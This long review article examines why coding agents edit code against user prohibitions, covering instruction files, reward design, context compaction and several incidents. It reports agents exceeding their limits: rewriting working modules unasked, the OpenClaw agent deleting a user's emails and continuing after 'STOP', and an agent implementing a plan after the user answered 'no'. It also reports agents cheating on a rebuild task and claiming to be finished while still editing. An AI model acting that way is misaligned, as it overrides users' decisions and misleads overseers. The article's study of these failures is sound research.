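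The experiment is good evidence against the claim that one surface always wins, since a few counterexamples are enough. But resampling four style conflicts can't show how often a system prompt would override "Don't change anything". A ban on edits creates a different kind of conflict, because obeying it can leave the task unfinished.

Skill descriptions lost most conflicts, but models followed 78.6% of the rules in them in the main benchmark, where instructions were not designed to conflict. A plug-in's instruction to fix every problem it finds could therefore cause edits when the user hasn't said whether to edit the code.

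### How CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md reach the model

The strong showing of project instruction files is less surprising given how harnesses deliver them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the wording that accompanies the file in its user message. In Claude Code, this message comes directly after the system prompt, as Anthropic's documentation confirms. Its introduction tells the model to adhere to the instructions and adds, "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI gives AGENTS.md a heading that names the project and a tag that labels the contents as instructions, but doesn't add a sentence about overriding default behavior.

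Copies of Claude Code's message that users have posted online also end with a caveat that the context may or may not be relevant to the task. Together, the two statements give the file priority over the model's defaults but let the model decide whether a particular line applies. That is sensible for a file that covers a whole project, since a rule about database changes is irrelevant to a question about fonts. But an agent might wrongly decide that a general prohibition, such as "ask before editing", was meant for larger jobs than its current one.

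The role also determines the file's rank under the Model Spec. Plain instructions in a user message have user authority, so a line in AGENTS.md ranks below the harness's developer instructions and equally with what the user types. If AGENTS.md contains an instruction to fix style errors whenever the agent sees them and the user then types "Don't change anything", the typed message should take precedence because it is later.

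If the agent read the same line in a file using a tool, the line would be tool output, like the source code, and would have no authority of its own.

### When the instruction file is out of date

Instruction files can stop matching the source code because developers change the code and forget to update the file. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. In one public case, the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a web framework, but a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

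To see which source agents follow, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each had working code that used one set of conventions, an instruction file that specified the opposite ones, and a request for a new feature. Implementing the feature required four or five choices between conventions, such as whether to report progress with print or a logging library. Each convention appeared in the code in some projects and in the instruction file in others, so a model's preference for one convention would not favour either source.

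Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each ran every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the researchers added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

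| | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported a conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
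| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code. Claude Code's reports show that it had noticed the disagreement. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the working code as wrong.

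People who complain about unrequested edits like Codex CLI's rewrites rarely trace them to their source. The user had asked only for a feature, but in 20 runs the agent also changed existing modules to match AGENTS.md. It removed a median of 198 lines from 9 files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the runs. A user who saw only the list of changed files might have thought the agent was ignoring instructions, when it was applying an old one too broadly.

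Following the file was a mistake if the file was out of date, but not if the team had just adopted a new convention that the code didn't use yet. The agent didn't have the information to tell which was true. *Precedent or Intent?* counted following a written rule over contrary examples as success. Claude Code followed the file and reported the conflict, which is defensible in an unattended run where it couldn't ask. Rewriting working modules is much harder to defend in either case.

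Xu and Wu attribute the results to the instruction hierarchy. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The effect of the added sentence fits this account, since the sentence makes "follow the code" an instruction too. But the researchers never delivered the same file in a different role, so they didn't test the effect of role separately. Agents might follow the file because it states a rule while the code only implies one. The added sentence also told agents both which source takes precedence and to report inconsistencies, and the second request may have made them look for inconsistencies.

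The position of the sentence is further evidence against the theory that the last instruction wins. Both harnesses put the user's personal file before the project file in the same message, so the sentence overrode outdated rules that came after it.

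## Does training on programming tasks make agents edit too readily?

A rule against editing has to overcome a model's default habit of editing. In Lim and Neo's question-only test, models given the same system prompt differed widely in how readily they edited, so part of the habit must come from the models themselves.

People usually suspect post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. The argument is that if nearly every training task calls for an edit, the model learns to edit even when the user wanted something else.

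### How a model learns to write patches

Post-training for coding usually combines two methods. The simpler one is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects records of coding sessions that went well and trains the model to reproduce each step. If the records all end in a patch (a set of changes to the code), the model learns to end with a patch. It also learns to make unnecessary changes if the patches include them.

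In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task and a program scores the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes giving binary rewards for correct answers in mathematics and using code execution as a training signal. For a coding task, the program typically runs tests and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely.

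Reinforcement learning appeals to developers because, as Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) argues, an agent that learns from its own attempts can go beyond what people have written down. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a large scale to real software projects, with a simple rule-based reward.

Rewards of this kind need tasks that a program can check. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the builders of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, selected such tasks. They collected changes that open-source Python projects had accepted, and kept those that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. Engineers then removed unclear tasks. This selection guarantees that every task has a checkable solution and that an agent fails if it leaves the repository unchanged.

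SWE-bench Verified is a test rather than a training set, but training tasks built the same way share this property. Gloaguen and colleagues believe that tasks requiring a change dominate reinforcement learning for coding models. Leading developers generally don't publish their mix of training tasks, so outsiders can't easily check this.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at one task, and training compares each score with the group's average. If 8 of 16 attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. An attempt in which the model explains the bug correctly but changes nothing fails the tests, so it counts the same as a patch that breaks the program, while a guessed patch has some chance of passing.

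### When would leaving the code alone pay?

A developer could change these incentives by adding tasks where there is nothing to fix. Let q be the share of such tasks, and let s be the rate at which the agent's edits succeed on the others. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct fix or for correctly leaving the code alone, and 0 otherwise. If it can't tell the two kinds of task apart, always editing earns (1 − q) × s per task on average, and never editing earns q. Leaving the code alone pays better when q > (1 − q) × s, which rearranges to

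q > s / (1 + s)

For an agent that fixes half of the real faults, the threshold is one third.

| Share of tasks that need no change | Average reward for always editing (s = 0.5) | Average reward for never editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The threshold is higher for more skilled agents. An agent that fixes 90% of the real faults would earn more reward by editing unless more than 47% of tasks needed no change. If 40% of tasks needed no change, that agent would still earn more by editing, while the weaker agent would earn more by leaving code alone.

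The example assumes that effort carries no penalty and that training leads the model to whichever policy gets more reward. Real training gradually shifts the habits the model started with. Two other assumptions matter more.

One assumption is that a needless edit earns no reward. If the only check is a test suite, a needless edit that breaks nothing will usually pass. If such edits pass at rate h, always editing earns (1 − q) × s + q × h, where q is the share of tasks that need no change and s is the success rate on the rest. Never editing then earns more only when q exceeds s / (s + 1 − h). With s at 0.5 and h at 0.9, that threshold is about 83%. Adding already-fixed bugs to the training set would therefore achieve little unless the reward also penalised the edit itself.

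The other is that the agent can't tell the tasks apart, though a real agent can try to reproduce the bug. If 20% of tasks need no change and s is 0.5, an agent that could always tell would earn 0.6 per task, while one that always edits would earn 0.4. Even a modest share of tasks needing no change would reward checking first and stopping when there is nothing to fix. If every training task needs a patch, the agent never earns anything by stopping, however good its evidence that nothing needs fixing.

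### Bug reports that someone had already dealt with

Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench, a benchmark of the kind of task that SWE-bench excludes. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each repository, and gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. In the basic setup, agents also had a working environment for running the code and the project's Git history, whose latest commit was the fix.

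The study covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each in its developer's coding harness. The agents made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then varied the prompt for two of the models. The percentages are the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| What the prompt added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
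|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| A request to edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue; if it isn't there, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last prompt roughly halved Sonnet 4.6's needless edits and cut GPT-5.4 mini's by about 70%. It did not reduce either model's success on the same bugs when they were still unfixed. Adding only an instruction to reproduce the issue made no difference to Sonnet 4.6's needless edits and increased GPT-5.4 mini's, perhaps because the prompt still included an instruction to fix the issue.

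More reasoning had no significant effect on how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone. It did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. In the main experiment, the rate at the highest setting was 60.5%.

Both models made more needless edits when evidence that the bug was already fixed was harder to find. Without the Git history and a ready environment, Sonnet 4.6's rate of avoiding such edits fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 60.5% to 52.5%. Adding a test for the fixed bug, which the agent could run and see pass, raised the rates to 72.7% and 70.0%. Many needless edits therefore seem to happen because the agent does not check whether the bug is still there, or checks but does not find that it is gone.

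In about a quarter of the sessions with a needless edit, Sonnet 4.6 had explicitly recognised that the bug was already fixed, so ignorance doesn't account for all of these edits. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge to classify what the agent did in each session. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the fix about equally often under the last two prompts in the table, in 79.5% and 81.0% of sessions, but left the code alone far more often under the prompt that allowed it to stop. The researchers conclude that the agent's behaviour depends on what it takes success to mean. The judge made errors, with a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 75.0% against human labels, but these affect the comparison between the prompts less because the same judge read both sets of sessions.

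Permission to stop also made the agents miss more necessary edits. In another experiment, the researchers applied a faulty patch from a weaker model to 150 tasks, so the code still needed work. With the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt that allowed abstaining, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Given the plain report, both models left half-fixed code alone at least as often as fully fixed code, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. These results don't fit a simple urge to edit. The agents seem to have reacted to signs that someone had already worked on the problem, but judged poorly whether the work was correct. So the worked example's assumption that an agent can't tell the tasks apart isn't far-fetched.

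FixedBench also differs from a user forbidding edits because its agents were not told to leave the code alone, and a bug report implies a request to fix something. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest "task-level sycophancy" as one description of the behaviour, meaning that the agent accepts the report's premise without questioning it.

### Asked to refactor ten times

Agents also keep editing when the user keeps asking. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. They gave agents 50 short, already clean Java programs and 10 highly graded student projects. For ten turns on each codebase, a model playing the developer asked for more refactoring without saying what to change or why. Across five models, this made 3,000 turns.

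The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns (15%). The first pass may have been worthwhile, since measures of code quality improved sharply after it, but later turns brought little gain. Yet on the short programs, the models rewrote 8 to 31 times as much code as the originals contained before they first stopped.

Claude Opus 4.8 first left a short program unchanged after about three turns on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 mostly kept editing until close to the tenth turn. Models that stopped usually started editing again as the requests continued. After its first unchanged turn, Opus 4.8 rewrote nearly seven times the original amount of code.

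Agents sometimes edited the code even in turns where they indicated that no further change was needed. Opus 4.8 did so in 24.3% of such turns on the short programs and 71.7% on the student projects. On the short programs, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 36.0% of such turns, GPT-5.4 in 16.0%, and the other two models in 4.0% each.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Jiang and colleagues found the stop claims with a keyword search, which flagged roughly 600 turns. The agent had changed nothing in 430 of them. The researchers count the other 170 or so as search errors when measuring the search's accuracy, but count the same turns as contradictions when evaluating the agents. Some are probably real contradictions, but in others the agent may have made one last edit and then reported that the code was now in good shape, which would not be a contradiction.

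The low GPT figures don't show that those models were more consistent. On the short programs, GPT-5.4 never stopped before the final turn, so any earlier claim to be finished must have come with an edit. Its 16.0% probably reflects how seldom it said it was finished.

Jiang and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't lead GPT-5.5 to stop, and that an expert-style user who gave concrete directions increased the amount of rewriting. The pattern also appeared in large open-source projects, though the edits were smaller relative to the code. The simulated user is a worst case by design, since it asks for the same vague improvement ten times, which few people do.

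The agents in this study made edits only after being asked to, so their fault was obeying the user too readily, which is nearly the opposite of breaking a prohibition. In both cases, though, an agent can judge that nothing needs changing and still make changes.

### Do agents change more than developers do?

If training rewarded any patch that passes, agents' patches might be full of unnecessary code. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for such code in 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI. They divided each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time, and reran the tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with the human developers' patches for the same tasks.

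On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent patch changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's. But 61% of the extra edits were in test files, which many reviewers would welcome, and only 21% were in code. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, both figures were a little over 20%.

The comparison depends on how strictly "unneeded" is defined. Tests miss some behaviour that matters, so Goel and colleagues also used a second standard, which no longer counted a block as unneeded if undoing it had the same effect on behaviour as the developer's own patch. By this standard, agents did worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified by 4.5 percentage points. Overall, agents and developers seem to leave similar amounts of unneeded code when a task requires a change. This limits how much training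 can explain, but it is little evidence of whether agents hold back when no edit is needed, because every task in the study needed a patch.

Most of the unneeded code came from the steps where the agent wrote its fix. Leftovers from debugging accounted for only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified. The models therefore seem to include unneeded code as part of the fix itself, which is the kind of habit that training could instil. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded blocks from recorded sessions before using them for supervised fine-tuning.

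It is unclear whether better coding models make more unnecessary edits. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and the share of code that was needed was −0.59). On SWE-bench Verified, there was almost no relation. If better coding models always made more unnecessary edits, the relation should appear on both benchmarks.

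### What Moonshot says about Kimi K3

Moonshot attributes a habit of this kind to training. In its launch announcement for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026), the company lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. It says that because training placed particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets minor problems or unclear intentions. It advises users who need firm boundaries to state them in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md.

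This account deserves some weight because Moonshot knows how it trained the model. It also fits Kimi K3's edits in Lim and Neo's question-only test. But the announcement includes no experiment to test it, such as a comparison with a version trained on shorter tasks.

The mechanism also differs slightly from the one in the worked example. An agent that works alone for many hours has nobody to ask, so it has to settle small uncertainties itself. Training on such tasks could reward guessing what the user wants, even if some of the tasks needed no edits. That would explain edits after an ambiguous question better than edits after a clear prohibition.

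### Does reasoning training weaken obedience?

A broader explanation is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models worse at following instructions in general. Two studies measured instruction following before and after this kind of training, both using mathematics instead of code.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) used 420 mathematics problems with one to three extra constraints on the response. The researchers trained four small Qwen2.5 models on ordinary mathematics problems and compared how often each obeyed every constraint. The largest change was in the 7-billion-parameter general model.

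| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Obeyed every constraint | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Obedience fell in all four models under all three standard methods. Most of the drops were only a few problems out of 420, and the models obeyed few constraints to begin with. The format reward was worth only 0.1 and had nothing to do with the user's constraints, yet it nearly restored this model's earlier score. It made little difference to the two models specialised in mathematics.

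Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested each on general instruction-following prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt. On IFEval, a standard test, Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once fell by 9.8 points. The same pattern appeared with the other model and on a second test.

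The trained models had become more consistent, obeying some instructions every time and others never. If coding models behave the same way, better average compliance could hide instructions that a model has stopped following, and sending the request again wouldn't help.

The two studies' average results conflict, perhaps because one added constraints to mathematics problems and the other mostly tested unrelated requests. Neither shows that reasoning training generally stops models from following instructions. The models were small, and several had received little or no instruction-following training beforehand, so the results are weak evidence about commercial agents whose developers train both reasoning and instruction following.

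Reinforcement learning can also reward a model directly for following instructions. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model this way and found that it followed them substantially better, including in system prompts and conversations of several turns, which the training data didn't cover. The model's mathematical reasoning didn't get worse.

### Training a model to edit less

The best evidence that the reward affects editing comes from *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026). The researchers inserted small bugs into correct Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible fix, and measured how much more than that a model changed. In one example, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 when correcting a single line would have been enough.

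They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 4,141 such programs. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. A repair that passed scored

reward = 0.1 − e

where e is the excess edit, the share of the function that the model changed beyond what the smallest fix required. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a broken one.

To see which part of the reward mattered, the researchers also trained versions of the model with other rewards and tested all the versions on types of bug not used in training.

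| Reward | Bugs fixed | Average excess edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Passing the tests and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 |

With the same starting model, adding the penalty for large edits cut excess editing by nearly three quarters, and the model fixed slightly more bugs. Excess editing also fell on real Java bugs, from 0.114 for the untrained model to 0.060, though this small model fixed only about 7% of them before and after training. Its general coding ability didn't decline.

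Supervised fine-tuning on minimal repairs worked much less well. The model fixed 93.2% of bugs of the types it had trained on but only 45.8% of others, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. It had apparently learned to reverse particular bugs rather than to preserve code. *QiMeng-PRepair*, by Ke, Zhang and colleagues, also used reinforcement learning with a reward for small edits to make repairs more precise.

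Zhu and colleagues come closer than the other studies to isolating training as a cause, because they changed the reward and kept the model and the tasks the same. Their comparison of two rewards shows that a reward based only on tests leaves a tendency to over-edit that a penalty would reduce. It doesn't show that the test-only reward created this tendency, because the model may have had it already. Every program also contained a bug, so a model that changed nothing would always have failed. The model learned to make smaller edits, but this may not carry over to making no edit at all.

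### Other possible causes

FixedBench and the refactoring study tested finished models and did not train any, so their explanations of the behaviour are inferences. Gloaguen and colleagues write only that the bias "likely stems" from reinforcement learning on tasks that require a change.

Jiang and colleagues think the more likely cause is another kind of training, in which models learn from people's preferences between responses. Earlier research has found that this can reward agreeing with the user over being right. An agent that had learned to agree in this way would keep refactoring to please a user who keeps asking.

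The two explanations predict opposite behavior when a user forbids edits. A model that is over-eager to please should obey "Don't change anything", whereas a model that has learned that only patches succeed might still edit. Over-eagerness to please is therefore a plausible explanation for the refactoring results, but a poor one for edits the user explicitly forbade. When the user only asks a question, an over-eager model might or might not edit, depending on whether it expects a fix to please the user.

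Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, may also contribute. Public records of software development consist mostly of changes people made, and they contain little trace of the many times someone read a bug report and rightly did nothing. This is a plausible guess that none of these experiments tested.

The harness is harder to rule out as an explanation because FixedBench ran each model in its developer's own harness, so differences between models include differences in their system prompts. In the same benchmark, a request to edit the codebase cut GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstentions by 24 percentage points, and an explicit option to stop raised them by 28. Training may produce the habit of editing, but a sentence or two of instruction can change it substantially.

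A direct test would train two copies of the same model on coding tasks. One copy would see only tasks that need a patch. The other would see a mix in which perhaps half the tasks need no change, and the reward would penalise any edit to those. Researchers would then put both copies in the same harness and ask, "Why is this function slow? Don't change anything." If the first copy edited more often, the choice of training tasks would be the cause. Half is a sensible starting share because the threshold in the worked example never exceeds 50%, however good the model is at fixing bugs.

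## Why does a prohibition stop working later in a session?

Training and the system prompt affect an agent from its first reply, so they can't by themselves explain why it obeys "Don't change anything" for an hour and then edits a file. Something must also have changed during the session. The context may have grown so long that the instruction has less influence, or the user may have added many other rules. Compaction may have removed the instruction, or a later message may have seemed to allow edits.

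### A longer context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, an agent investigated a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules, which it read in a policy file on the second turn. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and the other five banned something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault.

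Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials when the report came at turn 5, but in only 33% when it came at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models with rule-by-rule results showed this pattern. The decline isn't inevitable, since Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule at any point in the session.

Failures rose with the number of tokens in the context, and the number of turns had no separate effect. The content of those tokens also mattered. In many trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Gamage also tested two of the models with neutral filler of similar length. For those two, the content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the harm.

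The bans may have faded faster partly because following them gives the model less to copy. Each reply that includes the incident number adds another example to the context, but a reply without bullet points is a much less obvious example. The final request also invited bullet points, so the model was already strongly inclined to use them. The test covered formatting rules in conversations of at most about 35,000 tokens, and nobody has repeated it with a ban on edits.

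Claude Code also became less likely to follow a requirement as a session went on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tested a rule that the agent put a marker comment in every function it added or changed. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session. At a steady rate, ten more functions would cut the odds by 44%, lowering compliance from 95% to 91%. The actual decline was uneven. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. Compliance differed by 26 percentage points between two of the tasks, so the kind of work may matter more than the length of the session.

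### Many rules at once

Users often respond to a bad edit by writing another rule. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 repositories, in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetime and older instructions were less likely to be deleted.

Models follow a smaller share of their rules once there are enough of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimated how many word-replacement rules GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could follow while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The limit was about 37 or 38 rules, and half that when the text had the most words to replace for its length.

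The evidence from coding agents is mixed. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Dente, Satriani and Papotti in which agents broke more structural constraints as a coding task's requirements accumulated. But in McMillan's sessions, lengthening CLAUDE.md from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference, and the statistics favoured no effect over a small one. The extra lines imitated ordinary project notes, and many of them probably had no bearing on the function the agent was writing.

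A longer list of rules also makes an agent more likely to break at least one, even if it is no less likely to follow each rule. If an agent follows each rule with probability p, and the rules are independent, it follows all n of them with probability pⁿ. With 30 rules, an agent that follows each one 99% of the time will follow them all in 74% of sessions. At 95%, it will follow them all in only 21%. A user who cares about one ban on edits needs to know whether the agent becomes less likely to follow that ban, and the tests with keywords and word replacements don't measure this.

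### What compaction leaves out

Compaction can remove a ban that the model could otherwise still read, even in a long context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents in OpenCode on tasks long enough to need repeated compaction, with the agent's own model writing the summaries. One task was to rebuild a command-line program from scratch. Only the first message stated the rules against copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original.

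The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, rising to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that had dropped out did not come back. Rules were lost even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitting 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

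Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which they identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction.

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 19% |

"Don't change anything" is the kind of instruction that was lost most often when a model summarized the session. The proposed explanation is that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the ban. Half-finished code may also preserve traces of a lost feature request, but there is usually no such trace of a lost ban. The exact percentages depend on the automated judge, and the overall loss was 24.5% with a second judge.

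The study didn't measure whether agents in those sessions then did what the user had forbidden. On the program-rebuilding task, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing rules in compaction can't be why they started.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

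The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents made deletions in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the rule. Losing the rule made a forbidden action far more likely, but most agents without it still deleted nothing.

In a wider test, summaries and other compaction methods kept only 17% of user constraints on average. In coding sessions with constraints taken from real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. These figures are much lower than the 81% that survived in the Claude Code sessions. The gap may be partly because most of the models writing the summaries were small, and many of the histories joined several conversations, which could make an early rule look out of date. Even GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98% of constraints, depending on the material.

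Shortening the context can remove a constraint even when the remaining text isn't rewritten. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last five turns of each history, almost every constraint placed at the start vanished. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests instead that constraints disappear because compaction rewrites the context, not because it shortens it. It relies on an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many tasks as summarising did. But that experiment counted solved tasks rather than surviving constraints, and both methods kept the original request in the context. A ban is safe only if the compaction method keeps the user's own messages or records the rule separately. In Wang and colleagues' study, a small model that copied constraints from the user's messages into a separate list preserved over 90% of them.

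Lost rules probably explain only a minority of complaints about coding agents. Tang and colleagues attributed few of the episodes they studied to lost context, though such a loss is easy to miss in a log.

### The OpenClaw email case

The inbox experiment was modelled on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had started deleting her email. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction," she wrote, "it lost my original instruction". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted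 hundreds of messages.

Yue says compaction removed the instruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this diagnosis to her. It is credible because she had access to the session and Wang and colleagues later produced the same failure under controlled conditions. But confirming it would require the compaction summary, which her posts don't include.

Compaction also doesn't explain the whole incident. After the compaction she describes, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to her computer and kill the processes. Perhaps the harness didn't deliver her messages to the model while it was working, or perhaps the model received them and carried on. A reader of her posts suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive.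 Yue replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

### "Shall I implement it? No"

A ban can also fail when it is the user's latest message. In *Shall i implement it?*, the developer bretonium (2026) posted an exchange from March in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenCode, asked whether to implement a plan. The user answered "no", and the agent implemented it.

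In the discussion mirrored on frontpage, a commenter copied the agent's reasoning from the full session. The reasoning starts with the user's refusal, then suggests that the user was objecting to the request for permission, "meaning 'just do it, stop asking'". It cites a system reminder, "Your operational mode has changed from plan to build", as confirmation.

The user had typed only one word, so that reminder came from the harness. OpenCode has planning and building modes, and it notifies the model when the mode changes. The reminder also permits file changes and shell commands, at least in the matching text used by tidev, a small separate harness.

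The reminder was persuasive because of what the model had been told earlier. While the agent is planning, OpenCode's prompt includes the statement that the user does "not want you to execute yet". OpenCode's *tweak*, a code change from 2025 or earlier, attaches this text to the user's message. If the mode-change text arrived the same way, the model received a refusal and a permission to edit side by side, both under the user's role.

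When a user answers "no" but has switched to build mode, the right inference depends on how often people change modes for other reasons, which isn't visible to the model. As a made-up example, suppose that of every 100 users who answer "no", 98 mean "don't implement it" and 2 mean "stop asking and do it". If both of the impatient users have switched to build mode, and so have 5 of the other 98, perhaps by accident or to work on something else, then five of the seven users in build mode still mean no. If only one of the 98 has switched, two of the three in build mode want the agent to go ahead.

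Even then, permission to edit isn't a request to edit. The agent could have replied, "Understood. What would you like instead?" That would have taken one message, while a wrong guess meant unwanted changes. The model had also suggested the "stop asking" reading before it cited the reminder, so the reminder may have reinforced an existing mistake, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a decision.

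Commenters defended the agent on other grounds. Some thought that a user who wanted nothing done would not reply, so a bare "no" had to be a request for something. bretonium explained the "no" by writing, "Because i decided that i don't want this functionality." Others suspected that an earlier instruction had told the agent to stop asking for permission, and bretonium published the full session in response. One commenter pointed out that in Cline, another coding agent, switching modes is the only way to approve a plan. A model in Cline would be right to treat the switch as approval, but an explicit "no" should still have outweighed it.

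### How long does "yet" last?

"Don't code yet" contains an end point that the user may never announce. Wang and colleagues treat such a constraint as binding until the user changes it, withdraws it, or its scope ends. The last of these is often hard to detect. After a plan for a new settings page, a user might continue in any of these ways:

| User's next message | Is the ban lifted? |
|---|---|
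| "Why did you choose a database for this?" | No |
| "Can we make the button blue?" | Unclear: a question about the plan or a request for a change |
| "The second option looks good" | Unclear: a choice between plans or approval to start |
| "Go ahead" | Yes, for this plan |

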